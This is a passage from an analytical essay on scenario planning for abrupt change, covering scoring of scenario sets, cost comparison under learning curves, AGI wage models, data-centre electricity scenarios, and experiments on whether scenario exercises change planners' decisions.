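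Updating a scenario set therefore has two parts. The easier one is setting a new starting position. The other is checking regularly whether the ends of the axes still make sense and whether events have introduced a kind of action that nobody had listed. For the 2023 British set, a good time to check would have been when AI first carried out long tasks by itself, because that ruled out one end of the capability axis. A team could agree on such triggers when it publishes a set, as the Dutch water planners agree on signposts.

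### Never imagined, cut or ignored

When an abrupt change surprises planners, people often blame a lack of imagination, and sometimes they are right. The rail route across Panama, for example, was missing because nobody had thought to include it. The best remedies are to consult people from outside the field and to use techniques such as the premortem.

In other cases somebody imagined the change and somebody else left it out. Greenpeace had published a scenario with far more solar power, but governments mostly relied on official projections. The 2023 British team described superintelligence but left it out of the scenarios, and the 2026 team dropped the open-source breakthrough. CFG left its most sudden take-off out of its main factors. These teams needed a better way to decide what to keep and a published list of what they had rejected, not more brainstorming.

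Removing a future is often reasonable, since a set that keeps everything is useless. A team has good reason to permanently reject a scenario that contradicts itself. If the team removes a scenario because it is unlikely by 2030, that is a judgement about probability, which the team should state and revisit. Whether a scenario overlaps with another depends on the decision being made. For a department worried about who can get hold of powerful AI, Unpredictable Advanced AI and Take-Off barely overlap.

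A set can also include the abrupt change that later happens and still have no effect on decisions. Shell's 1972 scenarios contained an oil crisis, yet most of the company's main decision centres did not act on them. A more varied set would not have solved that problem, and might have made it worse by giving managers more comfortable futures to choose from.

Outsiders can usually tell whether the final set of scenarios includes a particular abrupt change. If it doesn't, they need the working papers to find out whether the team considered that change and cut it, or never imagined it. Publishing the shortlist and the reason for each rejection would take almost no extra work.

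### How to test a set

The easiest way to contain an abrupt change is to make the range enormous. Any test of a scenario set should therefore penalise width as well as misses. For a quantity such as solar capacity, one simple score is

log₁₀(highest / lowest) + k × miss

where the miss is how far the real value fell outside the range, in powers of ten, and a lower score is better. The weight k reflects how costly it is to miss. It adapts a rule that forecasters use to grade ranges.

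Suppose the outcome is 1,000 gigawatts, and three scenario sets run from 200 to 400, from 400 to 1,600, and from 50 to 5,000. With k at 5, they score about 2.3, 0.6 and 2.0, where lower is better. The first set scores badly because it misses the outcome, and the third does almost as badly because it rules out so little.

The same idea works for events. *Polyscene* named 5 of the 15 country pairs and covered all three wars. Simply naming the hostile pairs covered two of the wars with 3 pairs. Naming all 15 pairs would have covered every war but been useless to a planner. On this evidence the program and the simple rule are about equally efficient, and three wars are too few to separate them. Anyone testing a new method should compare it with a simple rule like this one, since otherwise its successes may come only from things that everybody knew.

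Changes in how a system works are harder to score, because people may disagree about whether they happened. Before publication, a team could list several observable events for each scenario, with dates, and give the list to graders who had no part in writing the scenarios. The graders would also need to know what the set rules out, because the test is meaningless if no event could count as a miss.

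A good set must also be useful for the decision. In the earlier power-grid example, including the abrupt future helped because it could change the choice of plan. Even a very varied set might not help if a government would choose the same plan in every scenario. Testers should ask which plan looked best without the break, and how badly that plan performs when the break occurs.

One set is not enough to judge a method, since a poor method can succeed once by luck. Researchers would have to collect dozens of sets from different fields and grade them in the same way. The 2026 British scenarios could be among them, but graders will have to wait, because the new edition no longer lists turning points for each scenario, and in its narratives the slowdown in AI progress comes in 2028 and the most powerful systems in 2029.

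## Whether costs can be compared across an abrupt change

A scenario set may include the right abrupt change and still mislead a finance ministry, because each plan's costs usually reflect conditions before the change. Each cost is normally a quantity multiplied by a price. The quantity depends on productivity, which is how much a worker or machine can produce. A discount rate or cost of capital then makes spending in different years comparable, as in RTE's yearly payments for power plants. An abrupt change can alter quantities, prices, productivity and the rates used to compare years.

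Suppose a tax office is choosing how to answer questions from the public. Plan X employs 1,000 people at €50,000 each and costs €50 million a year. Plan Y employs 200 people at the same salary, spends €45 million on computing and costs €55 million. If the price of computing falls by 90%, Plan Y costs €14.5 million, far less than Plan X. But if cheap software also lets each of Plan X's employees answer four times as many questions, Plan X needs only 250 people and costs €12.5 million, which makes it the cheaper plan again. Nobody could have predicted either reversal from the original figures.

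Discount rates would change too. People who expect to be much richer in ten years want a high return before they will put off spending, so a technology that greatly speeds up growth would push up interest rates. Projects that take decades to pay back would then look worse than they do today.

### Learning curves

Some technologies get cheaper as people build more of them, so their cost depends partly on which pathway a government chooses. The usual rule is the learning curve, also called Wright's law:

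c(z) = c₀ · (z / z₀)⁻ᵇ

Here z is cumulative output, and c₀ is the cost when z was z₀. Each doubling of z multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. If the cost falls 20% with each doubling, 2⁻ᵇ is 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

Suppose a new battery costs €100 after factories have made 1,000 of them, and the cost falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles. It then costs €80 after 2,000 units, €64 after 4,000 and €51 after 8,000. If a rival product costs €60, the battery becomes cheaper than the rival after about 4,900 units. By then buyers have paid about €52,000 more than they would have paid for the rival, and later savings offset this once cumulative output reaches about 11,000. A planner who used today's €100 would reject the battery, and if everyone did the same, the cost would stay at €100 because no more batteries would be made.

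The curve is smooth, but it can still lead to abrupt change in the system because buyers may switch quickly once the new product is cheaper.

The main alternative is a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year however much anyone builds. If costs fall with time, a government can wait, but if they fall with output, somebody has to buy the expensive early units. As Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) explain in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, the two rules are hard to tell apart while output grows exponentially. Solar energy grew by an average of 44% a year for thirty years. On a 20% learning curve, that growth would cut costs by about 11% every year, the same steady decline as under Moore's law. The difference would show only if growth slowed, for example to 20% a year, when costs on the learning curve would fall by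 only about 6% a year.

### What models expected solar power to cost

Way and colleagues compared 2,905 past projections of solar costs with what happened. The projections came from nine groups that run integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy and the climate, and which the IPCC uses in its reports. On average, they projected that the investment cost of solar power would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected a fall as large as 6% a year. It fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would leave 77% of the original cost, while the actual rate leaves 20%.

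Many of these models already contained learning curves, but the modellers had added a floor below which the cost could never fall, as well as the usual cap on the pace of building. Without limits, a model that takes into account the low cost at the end of a learning curve will project enormous purchases of panels at once to reach it. But nobody knew where the limits should be, and solar costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors. The modellers had ruled out the rapid change to keep their results plausible.

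Way and colleagues left out the floors and estimated both the trend and its uncertainty from past data. Their version of the learning curve is

log cₜ − log cₜ₋₁ = −b · (log zₜ − log zₜ₋₁) + uₜ + 0.19 · uₜ₋₁

where uₜ is a random shock in year t. The size of the shocks comes from the technology's own history, and about a fifth of each shock carries over into the next year. Running the equation many times gives a range of future costs, including some in which the cost rises.

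Earlier researchers had tested the method on 50 technologies by making forecasts as if from various past dates. They made about 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and the errors were about as large as the method predicted. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. The forecasts were less accurate for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, because their record is short and volatile. In the energy tests, the team gave the method the true later output of each technology. The tests therefore show that the method can estimate costs for a given level of output, but not that it can predict output.

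### The cost of three energy transitions

The team used these forecasts to estimate the cost of three pathways for the world's energy system from 2021 to 2070. The Fast Transition eliminates fossil fuels by around 2050 and the Slow Transition by around 2070. In No Transition, fossil fuels continue to dominate. All three supply the same energy services, which grow by 2% a year.

In 2050 the Fast Transition costs about $5.9 trillion a year and No Transition about $6.3 trillion, even though the Fast Transition includes $140 billion more spending on electricity networks. Over the whole period, the Fast Transition is expected to save about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% and $5 trillion at 5%. It has roughly an 80% chance of being cheaper than No Transition, whatever the discount rate. A pathway that relies mainly on nuclear power costs about $25 trillion more than No Transition at the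 1.4% rate.

This result is much stronger than a single cost estimate because it allows for wide uncertainty about prices. In the Fast Transition, the 95% range for solar power in 2050 runs from $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. But the 80% figure assumes that the world builds at the speed set in the scenario. Way and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this speed and that keeping to it will probably require government policies. In their defence, solar, wind and batteries grow somewhat more slowly in the Fast Transition than they have in the past.

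Another objection is that higher production may not be what makes a technology cheaper, since research spending may lower its cost and raise output at the same time. Way and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they repeated the analysis with Moore's law, under which costs fall with time rather than with production, so their totals do not depend on production causing the decline. However, the argument for buying early to bring down the price holds only if higher production lowers costs.

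They also use levelised costs, which RTE considers unsuitable for comparing whole electricity mixes. They reduce the problem by counting batteries, electrolysers and networks separately, and by assuming that networks never get cheaper. Part of the problem remains because their solar cost data come from countries where solar was a small part of the supply. In a system with much more solar, panels will more often produce power that nobody needs at the time.

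Fossil fuel prices are a clearer example of a cost that the change would alter. All three pathways use the same price forecasts for oil, coal and gas, although giving up oil would probably push its price down. Way and colleagues accept that this could happen. Cheaper oil would reduce the remaining fuel bill in the Fast Transition, but it would also give some countries a reason to keep burning oil.

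The method needs a long record of costs, so it cannot price a technology that is still being invented. It would have helped planners in 2010 take the existing solar trend seriously, but it would not have helped anyone price shale gas before drillers had worked out how to extract it cheaply.

### Pindyck on the price of catastrophe

None of these totals includes damage from climate change. When Way and colleagues add it, the expected saving from the Fast Transition at a 5% discount rate rises from about $5 trillion to between $31 trillion and $255 trillion. The range is wide because the total then depends largely on the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. This is the least certain number in the calculation, and they tried values from $30 to $300.

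The American government estimated the social cost of carbon with integrated assessment models that convert warming into lost output. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, called such models "close to useless" for policy analysis in *Climate Change Policy* (2013). In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he said even that was generous, because the models make people think they know more than they do.

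His main example is the damage function, the equation that gives the share of GDP left after warming of T degrees. In William Nordhaus's well-known DICE model, it is

1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

Pindyck argues that no theory or data supports this shape or the values of π₁ and π₂. A modeller could just as well use T³. If we drop the π₁ term and set each version so that 2°C of warming costs 2% of GDP, the losses at 1°C are 0.5% with T² and 0.3% with T³, which would be very hard to distinguish in economic statistics. At 6°C they are 16% and 36%. We therefore cannot tell from observations of mild warming how bad severe warming would be, although Pindyck thinks the possibility of a catastrophe should be the main reason for strict climate policy.

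Some modellers respond by giving π₁ and π₂ probability distributions and running the model thousands of times. Pindyck replies that this just replaces arbitrary numbers with arbitrary distributions. In earlier work he compared three plausible distributions for future warming with the same average and spread. They implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming.

He also sets out the case for the models, and expects the economists John Weyant, Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock to find his verdict too harsh. Every model simplifies, but climate change has so many interacting parts that people need models to keep track of them. Governments also have to put some value on carbon. If they ask experts instead of using these models, the experts will rely on models in their heads, which nobody else can inspect.

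Pindyck nevertheless prefers expert opinion, perhaps with a simple and transparent model. But in a later essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), he describes the large models as valuable for analysis and teaching, and says their limits are no reason to give up on estimating the social cost of carbon.

The modellers' last argument is their best. Because DICE is a published equation, a critic can replace T² with T³ and see how the results change, which is much harder to do with an expert's intuition. Experts have not observed 6°C of warming either. This argument justifies using models to find out which assumptions matter, but it does not justify publishing one number for the social cost of carbon as if it had been measured.

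### Wages on the way to AGI

Economists who model advanced AI have even less evidence about the change they describe. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all human work into tiny tasks of varying complexity. In their model, technology advances at a steady exponential rate and automates the simplest tasks first. AGI arrives when machines can do every task.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
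|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never complete | Rise throughout |
| Baseline AGI | Complete within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, then a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

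Output grows by about 2% a year in business as usual and eventually by 18% a year in the AGI scenarios.

The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one cannot easily be made up with more of another. As long as workers are scarce relative to machines, human labour is a bottleneck and earns a high wage. Automation crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers wages, while investment in machines makes the remaining human work scarcer and raises them. Labour stops being scarce when

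Φ / (1 − Φ) > K / L

where Φ is the automated share of tasks and K/L is the amount of capital per worker. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per worker. Without further investment, labour would lose its scarcity when machines could do 82% of tasks, well before AGI. Investment raises the threshold, but complete automation crosses it however much anyone invests. Their starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 in the model's units, and after the collapse it is 0.5, a fall of nearly two-thirds.

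The discount rate changes just as dramatically. In a standard model like this one, it settles at

r = ρ + η · g

where g is the growth rate, ρ measures people's impatience, and η measures how quickly an extra euro matters less as they get richer. Korinek and Suh set ρ at 4% and η at 2. Growth of 2% therefore gives a discount rate of 8%, and growth of 18% gives 40%. RTE's imaginary 40-year and 20-year power plants, which cost €400 million and €289 million a year at 7%, would cost about €1.7 billion and €0.9 billion at 40%. A cost table from before the change would have made long-lived projects look far too attractive.

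The abrupt change comes from the assumption that human tasks can only get so complex. If there is no limit and enough hard tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. But when Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it a tenth of total income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

The main scenarios leave out most of the costs a finance ministry would face. Technology advances by itself, so nobody pays to develop it. A single representative household receives both the wages and the profits, so the collapse in wages does not make anyone poor. The scenarios also omit retraining and unemployment. Korinek and Suh identify one trade-off in an extension of the model: slower automation could benefit workers considerably, but society would give up a growing share of output. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of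 AI* (2024), Korinek concludes from the differences between the four scenarios that economic policy must be able to adapt.

### A model that pays for its AI

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost of developing AI in its model. The researchers work with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In the model, the world invests in chips, data centres and research. Computing power then automates tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment.

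The speed of automation depends mainly on a setting called the "FLOP gap", which is how much more computing power the hardest tasks require than the easiest. Suppose the computing power available for AI grows tenfold every year. If the hardest tasks need a hundred times as much as the easiest, automation takes two years from start to finish. If they need a hundred million times as much, it takes eight. Nobody has measured this gap, so the user in effect chooses whether the change is abrupt.

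GATE's assumptions about the decision maker also produce an abrupt jump. By default, an imaginary planner knows in advance that automation will pay off and invests for everybody's benefit. This planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), calls unrealistic. World output grows by 23% in 2027. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* singled out this growth figure, which Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* considers extremely unlikely.

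Optional settings make the results less extreme. In one, the planner does not know how much computing power automation will require and learns from what happens, which tends to delay investment. In another, companies invest too little in research because their competitors share the benefits. A third removes displaced workers from the labour force permanently, whereas by default they move smoothly into other work. Erdil and colleagues have no intermediate setting in which workers retrain, look for jobs and are unemployed for a time, although most of the costs to a government would arise in that case.

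GATE also produces no prices, wages or interest rates, so nobody could use it to fill in a cost table. It leaves out shortages of training data and the robots that AI would need for physical work, which makes automation look too easy. But it leaves out AI's contribution to research in other fields too, which makes growth look too slow.

Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that the numerical predictions are much less reliable than the broad patterns. In an outside assessment, *GATE review*, Golub praises the model as a rich framework for connecting AI with the wider economy. Both judgements are close to Pindyck's view of what climate models are good for.

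### Electricity for data centres

The International Energy Agency's scenarios are much closer to a decision governments face now. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* starts from industry projections of how many servers manufacturers will ship. Data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world total. The last column of the table shows the average growth needed to reach each case from that level.

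| Case | Main assumption | Use in 2035 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI and fewer supply problems | More than 1,700 TWh | 14% |
| Base | Current industry outlook | About 1,200 TWh | 10% |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI, better hardware and software | About 970 TWh | 8% |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption and local bottlenecks | About 700 TWh | 5% |

Lift-Off is hardly an abrupt change. Consumption had already grown by 12% a year over the previous five years, and it rose by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In Lift-Off, unlike the other cases, fast growth continues for another decade. No case includes AI that speeds up its own development, or a new kind of chip that needs a hundredth of the power.

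The IEA's comparison of the cases describes electricity use but doesn't estimate the cost of preparing for the wrong case, so a government still has to work that out. If it prepares for Lift-Off and gets Headwinds, electricity customers may pay for power lines that nobody needs. If it makes the opposite mistake, data centres wait for a connection, and the country loses whatever they would have produced.

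The timing makes such mistakes likely. A data centre can be running in two to three years, whereas NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA* reports that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Grid planners therefore have to commit before they know which data centres companies will build. The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, says that bottlenecks have made the most aggressive short-term growth less likely, but that investment in removing them could lead to even higher demand after 2030, which is about when a line started today would open.

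### What planners can still compare

Planners can often compare ranges when they cannot compare single figures. If the same plan is cheapest throughout a range, they can choose it without knowing the exact figure. A range can also show what every future in it has in common. In all four of the IEA's cases, for instance, data centres use at least 285 TWh a year more in 2035 than in 2024. A power company can plan to supply that much with some confidence and treat only the rest as a gamble, but this approach doesn't protect it against futures outside the range.

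A break-even condition requires even less knowledge of prices after the change. Suppose a training course costs €20,000 and raises a worker's pay by €2,000 a year for as long as the job exists. Without discounting, the course pays for itself if the job lasts ten years. If AI has a constant chance each year of taking over the job, the course is worthwhile on average when that chance is below 10%. A ministry can use this result without predicting wages under AGI, because it only has to judge whether the risk to that job is above or below 10% a year.

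Irreversible commitments are also fairly easy to compare, because governments make them at today's prices. Two plans might each spend €2 billion by 2030. In one, all the money goes into a line to a single group of data centres. In the other, €1.5 billion goes into transformers and land that the company could use elsewhere or sell. An ordinary cost table would show the same total for both, but if the data centres are never built, the first plan loses €2 billion and the second €500 million. A table of policy pathways could easily include a column for unrecoverable spending.

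Planners can also put a price on keeping an option open. Suppose a grid company is unsure whether demand near a town will be low or high in five years. The costs, in millions of euros, are invented:

| Plan | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Build a large line now | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Build a small line now, and a second one if needed | 600 | 1,400 |
| Build a small line on pylons that can carry more cables later | 650 | 1,050 |

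The option costs €50 million, the extra price of the stronger pylons. If high demand has probability p, the expected costs of the three plans, in € million, are 1,000, 600 + 800p and 650 + 400p. The plan with stronger pylons has the lowest expected cost whenever p is between 12.5% and 87.5%. At 50%, it saves €150 million on average compared with either of the other plans. The company can therefore agree to pay for the stronger pylons even if its experts disagree widely about AI.

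The calculation still includes one cost from after the change, the cost of expanding later. That cost could double if AI companies worldwide order cables at the same time. The pylons would then be the best choice for any p between about 6% and 44%, and above that the company should build the large line at once. Whether or not the cost doubles, the option is worth buying across a wide range of probabilities, but the company needs to know whether it could buy the cables when it wanted them. NS Energy reported that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

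## Whether scenario exercises change judgements and decisions

Suppose the grid company in the pylon example holds a scenario workshop before it chooses a line. The participants may enjoy the day, rate the stronger pylons more highly than they did that morning, and persuade the board to buy them, and the company may then save money when demand rises. Each of these results is harder to establish than the one before. A feedback form is enough to find out whether people liked the workshop, but to judge whether it led to a better decision, researchers need to know what the company would have done without it and how both choices would have turned out.

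There have been few experiments, and most have measured changes in judgement. The literature review in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students.

### More confident or less?

Scenarios are supposed to make planners less certain of a single future. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) reported this effect among MBA students, who chose their own strategic issues and estimated figures such as a profit margin or market share, with a range around each estimate. Their ranges were wider after they had used scenarios.

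By contrast, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found in 1996 that psychology undergraduates who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. The students forecast matters such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population over five decades.

Phadnis and colleagues suggest two explanations. The MBA students knew more about their subject, and Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges simply because someone asked them twice. The two experiments also measured confidence differently. A story about Chicago can make a student feel that she understands crime better while showing her more ways the murder rate could change, so she might report more confidence and also give a wider range. Since the task, the participants and the measure all differed, the two results cannot show which difference mattered.

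Neither result shows that the students' confidence became more accurate. Widening the ranges is an improvement if people's 90% ranges contain the right answer only half the time, as often happens, but it makes the ranges less useful if they were already wide enough. Nobody can check the undergraduates' fifty-year forecasts until the 2040s.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock describes a different problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After experts worked through detailed scenarios for various political futures, including the break-up of Canada, the probabilities they gave those futures added up to well over 100%. Experts who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory were usually the better forecasters, but they were more prone to this error.

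Suppose an expert gives Canada a 70% chance of staying together and a 30% chance of breaking up. She then considers four stories for each outcome, and each seems 20% likely while she is thinking about it. The eight probabilities add up to 160%. Scaling them down to 100% raises her estimate of a break-up from 30% to 50%, just because half the stories end that way. With six stories about a break-up and two about unity, her estimate would be 75%.

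The number of scenarios a team writes about an abrupt change can affect how likely the change seems. For example, three of Cass-Beggs and da Mota's five AI scenarios feature superintelligence, so a reader who gave each scenario equal weight would put the probability of superintelligence at 60%. Planners can reduce this effect by assigning probabilities to broad classes of futures before they read any scenarios.

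### Freight planners at three agencies

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on experienced people who were assessing real projects. Three American transport agencies wanted advice on which roads, railways, ports and other links they would need over the next 30 years. The participants were company executives, government planners and other specialists, who were told that the agencies would use their evaluations.

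The experts first completed a questionnaire about the investments. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, keeping the mix of employers similar in every group. The experts read about their scenario, watched a video and discussed what it would mean for the region. Each expert then divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that scenario, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. They then completed the questionnaire a second time, and a third time after lunch, once they had seen all the scenarios and the other groups' votes.

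Experts at an ocean port changed 198 of 285 judgements between the first and last questionnaires, but their average confidence only moved from 81.1% to 81.4%. Experts at a state transport department changed 189 of 343, again with no clear shift in overall confidence. The individual changes largely cancelled out, so the averages alone don't show them.

In the state department's figures, the experts also recommended investing less often after the workshop, in 73% of cases compared with 80% before, though Phadnis and colleagues do not emphasise this. A finance ministry might care more about that change than about how confident the experts were.

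Experts who worked with a single scenario also tended to become more favourable towards the projects that suited it. At the port, when a group had found a project useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements about that project became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. When the group had found the project wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. The effect was moderate, since more than a third of the changed judgements about useful projects became less favourable.

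The experiment probably overstates this effect. The group's vote included each expert's own, so an expert who had come to like a railway for any reason could both give it points and rate it higher in the questionnaire. The experiment also had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. A day of discussion with well-informed colleagues might have changed many judgements even without the scenarios.

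Experts who had been most certain at the start changed about 36% of their judgements after using one scenario, while the others changed about 70% or more. Part of this gap comes from the scale, because someone who is already certain that a port should expand cannot become more favourable. But if the scale does not explain the whole gap, scenarios have least effect on the people with the firmest views, as Wack found with Shell's managers.

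In the third workshop, at a federal agency, the experts chose among four investment strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy committed money to specific projects, and the most flexible allocated money to a type of infrastructure without specifying projects.

| Strategy | Recommendations before | Recommendations after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
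| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This is the most useful result for planners concerned with abrupt change, because flexible plans, like the stronger pylons, limit the damage when planners are wrong. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because all 351 recommendations came from 27 people. The statistical test treated each person's 13 answers as independent, though they will tend to resemble each other. The questionnaire also mentioned how flexible each strategy was, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers hoped for. Half the recommendations were still for the least flexible strategy, perhaps because the experts thought American infrastructure needed immediate investment.

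These were also only recommendations, for which the experts would not be held accountable. The experiment did not track what the agencies later built.

### Games in which the right answer changes

Students are easier to divide into comparison groups. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students on framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a manager may approve a plan described as saving 200 of 600 jobs but reject the same plan described as losing 400. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so the improvement in quality may show only that they liked the method.

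*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) comes closest to showing that scenarios improve results. It used a business simulation with several rounds, in which players had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Players who imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if a player had done very well with the old strategy, so it may also help less in a government department whose methods have worked for decades.

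The simulation has a clear measure of success, which real planning rarely has. But it rewards switching by design, so it cannot show whether scenarios help people recognise when to switch or just make them more willing to switch. Suppose scenarios only make people more willing. If a necessary switch gains €10 million and an unnecessary one loses €5 million, the exercise makes money on average only when the chance that the old strategy has stopped working is above one in three. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding a version of the game in which the old strategy keeps working.

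Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. A 2001 field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful firms may simply have more time and money for scenario planning.

### Why there are so few tests

By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenario planning. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 23 ways to build scenarios and reports that researchers have tested few of them. Many management researchers distrust experiments because a laboratory removes the complexity that makes strategy difficult.

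Derbyshire and colleagues accept that the world is complex but still recommend experiments. They favour conceptual replications, which test the same idea with different people, tasks and measures, over exact ones. If scenarios made people more flexible in a student game, a freight workshop and a ministry, the finding would not depend on any one setting. The experiments on confidence show why the differences between replications need planning, since changing everything at once makes conflicting results impossible to explain.

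Case studies are more common than experiments, but organisations are more likely to publicise their successes than their failures. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* argues that success stories are very weak evidence and that researchers should study failures as well. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one. It suggests that interviews before a workshop can indicate how receptive an organisation will be. Warning signs include people who defend a failing strategy, put off a hard choice or leave it to somebody else. Two cases are too few to show how often this test works.

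Reviews of the whole literature reach similar conclusions. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, consider the research relevant to practice but low in rigour. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, looked for how the features of an exercise lead to its results. They found that most of the literature describes how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but seldom provides solid evidence for the features it recommends.

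The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 evaluations and related studies, many of them more relevant to government. It warns that even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy if their information is irrelevant, the people who matter do not support them, or the organisation has no place for them in its normal work. A better method of building scenarios would solve only the first of these.

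### One scenario at a time in the Netherlands

Dutch government departments have used scenarios more than most. In the 2008 survey, more than 90% of respondents used scenarios and almost 30% used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. But using a scenario can mean anything from testing a budget against it to copying a figure from it. A later study by the Dutch government's scientific council, cited by PBL, found that departments reflected little on how they used studies of the future and rarely learned from each other.

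Other researchers examined what officials did with a set of scenarios published in 2006. The housing and planning ministry used the whole set in only a few policy processes, and based important agreements about urban growth on a single scenario or forecast. "Randstad 2040", a strategy for the country's main urban region, used two scenarios, both with high economic growth. When the financial crisis began in 2008, the strategy didn't show which of its projects would still be worthwhile in a weak economy.

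Cost-benefit analyses of motorway extensions had a similar problem. Most presented only one scenario, even when the analysts had calculated others. It was usually the one with the most traffic growth, and the analyses described it as a middle estimate or a forecast. Suppose an extension costs €100 million and brings benefits worth €150 million if traffic grows quickly but only €70 million if it grows slowly. If the report includes only the first case, the minister sees a gain of €50 million but not the possible loss of €30 million.

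For air quality near roads, Dutch law required ministries to assume the highest traffic growth. This was cautious because more traffic means more pollution, although it could lead the government to spend too much on prevention. For a new motorway, the same assumption is optimistic because more traffic makes the road look more useful. A scenario that is cautious for one decision may therefore be optimistic for another, and officials who use only one scenario need to know in which direction it biases the result.

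Some officials also copied the figures without noticing that the scenarios assumed current policy would continue, so they could not properly measure what a new policy would add.

PBL reports several reasons for these departures from the intended use. Some officials did not know how to make policy for several futures at once, and many scenario studies gave them no practical guidance. Others thought that negotiations between so many organisations needed one simple picture of the future. The Randstad planners wanted high growth and worried that considering low growth would undermine investors' optimism. Analysts working on cost-benefit studies sometimes came under pressure to choose assumptions that favoured a particular result.

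PBL's guide can help officials who don't know what to do with a scenario set. It will help less with the last two motives, because the people who had them already understood how the choice of scenario would affect the result. For them, a rule that every cost-benefit analysis must publish its results in all the scenarios would probably work better than training.

According to PBL, Shell's policy was to test every significant investment proposal against different scenarios before deciding. A company can impose such a policy more easily than a government whose ministries, provinces and cities have to negotiate with each other. The policy ensures that scenarios are available when someone decides, but it does not guarantee good decisions, as Shell's nuclear investment showed. Many companies fail to carry the lessons of scenario exercises into their strategic decisions. *How To Make Scenario Planning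 Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) similarly advises companies to link scenario planning to their other processes.

### Three of the five British AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science says that departments across the British government have used its first AI scenarios and that the scenarios are in regular demand. This suggests that officials find them useful, but it does not show that any policy changed.

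Britain's health department adapted the scenarios, keeping three of the five and treating high AI capability as given. Three scenarios take less time to work through than five, and assuming high capability lets officials discuss how hospitals would use capable AI instead of arguing about whether it will arrive. The assumption also fits recent experience, since AI had passed the low end of the 2023 capability axis by 2026.

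However, the department can then no longer use the set to test plans that depend on capable AI. Suppose it decides to train fewer radiologists because AI will read most scans. If AI turns out to be excellent at common conditions but unreliable on rare ones, hospitals will be short of radiologists, who take more than ten years to train. None of the remaining scenarios would prompt officials to look for that problem.

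As with Dutch traffic growth, which assumption is cautious depends on the decision. Assuming high AI capability is cautious for a plan to protect hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks, because it makes the attackers stronger, but optimistic for a plan that counts on AI to save staff time. The department could keep its three scenarios for most purposes and add a short fourth one, in which AI performs worse than expected, for any proposal that relies on AI to save staff time.

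### Crisis exercises at RAND

RAND's "Infinite Potential" exercises on advanced AI put people under more pressure than a planning workshop does. Players act as senior American officials and have to respond to a crisis. They might discover, for example, that nobody at the table knows who could order a data centre to shut down, a gap that is easy to miss in a written scenario.

A conclusion from such a game is evidence about what the players thought and did under conditions the designers chose. Different players or a different opening event might have produced another result, so a pattern that recurs across many sessions deserves more weight than a dramatic choice in one. Even then, players who recommend an emergency plan have changed only their own judgement, and the government's decision doesn't change until someone writes the plan and gives an agency the money and authority to carry it out.

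### How a government could find out

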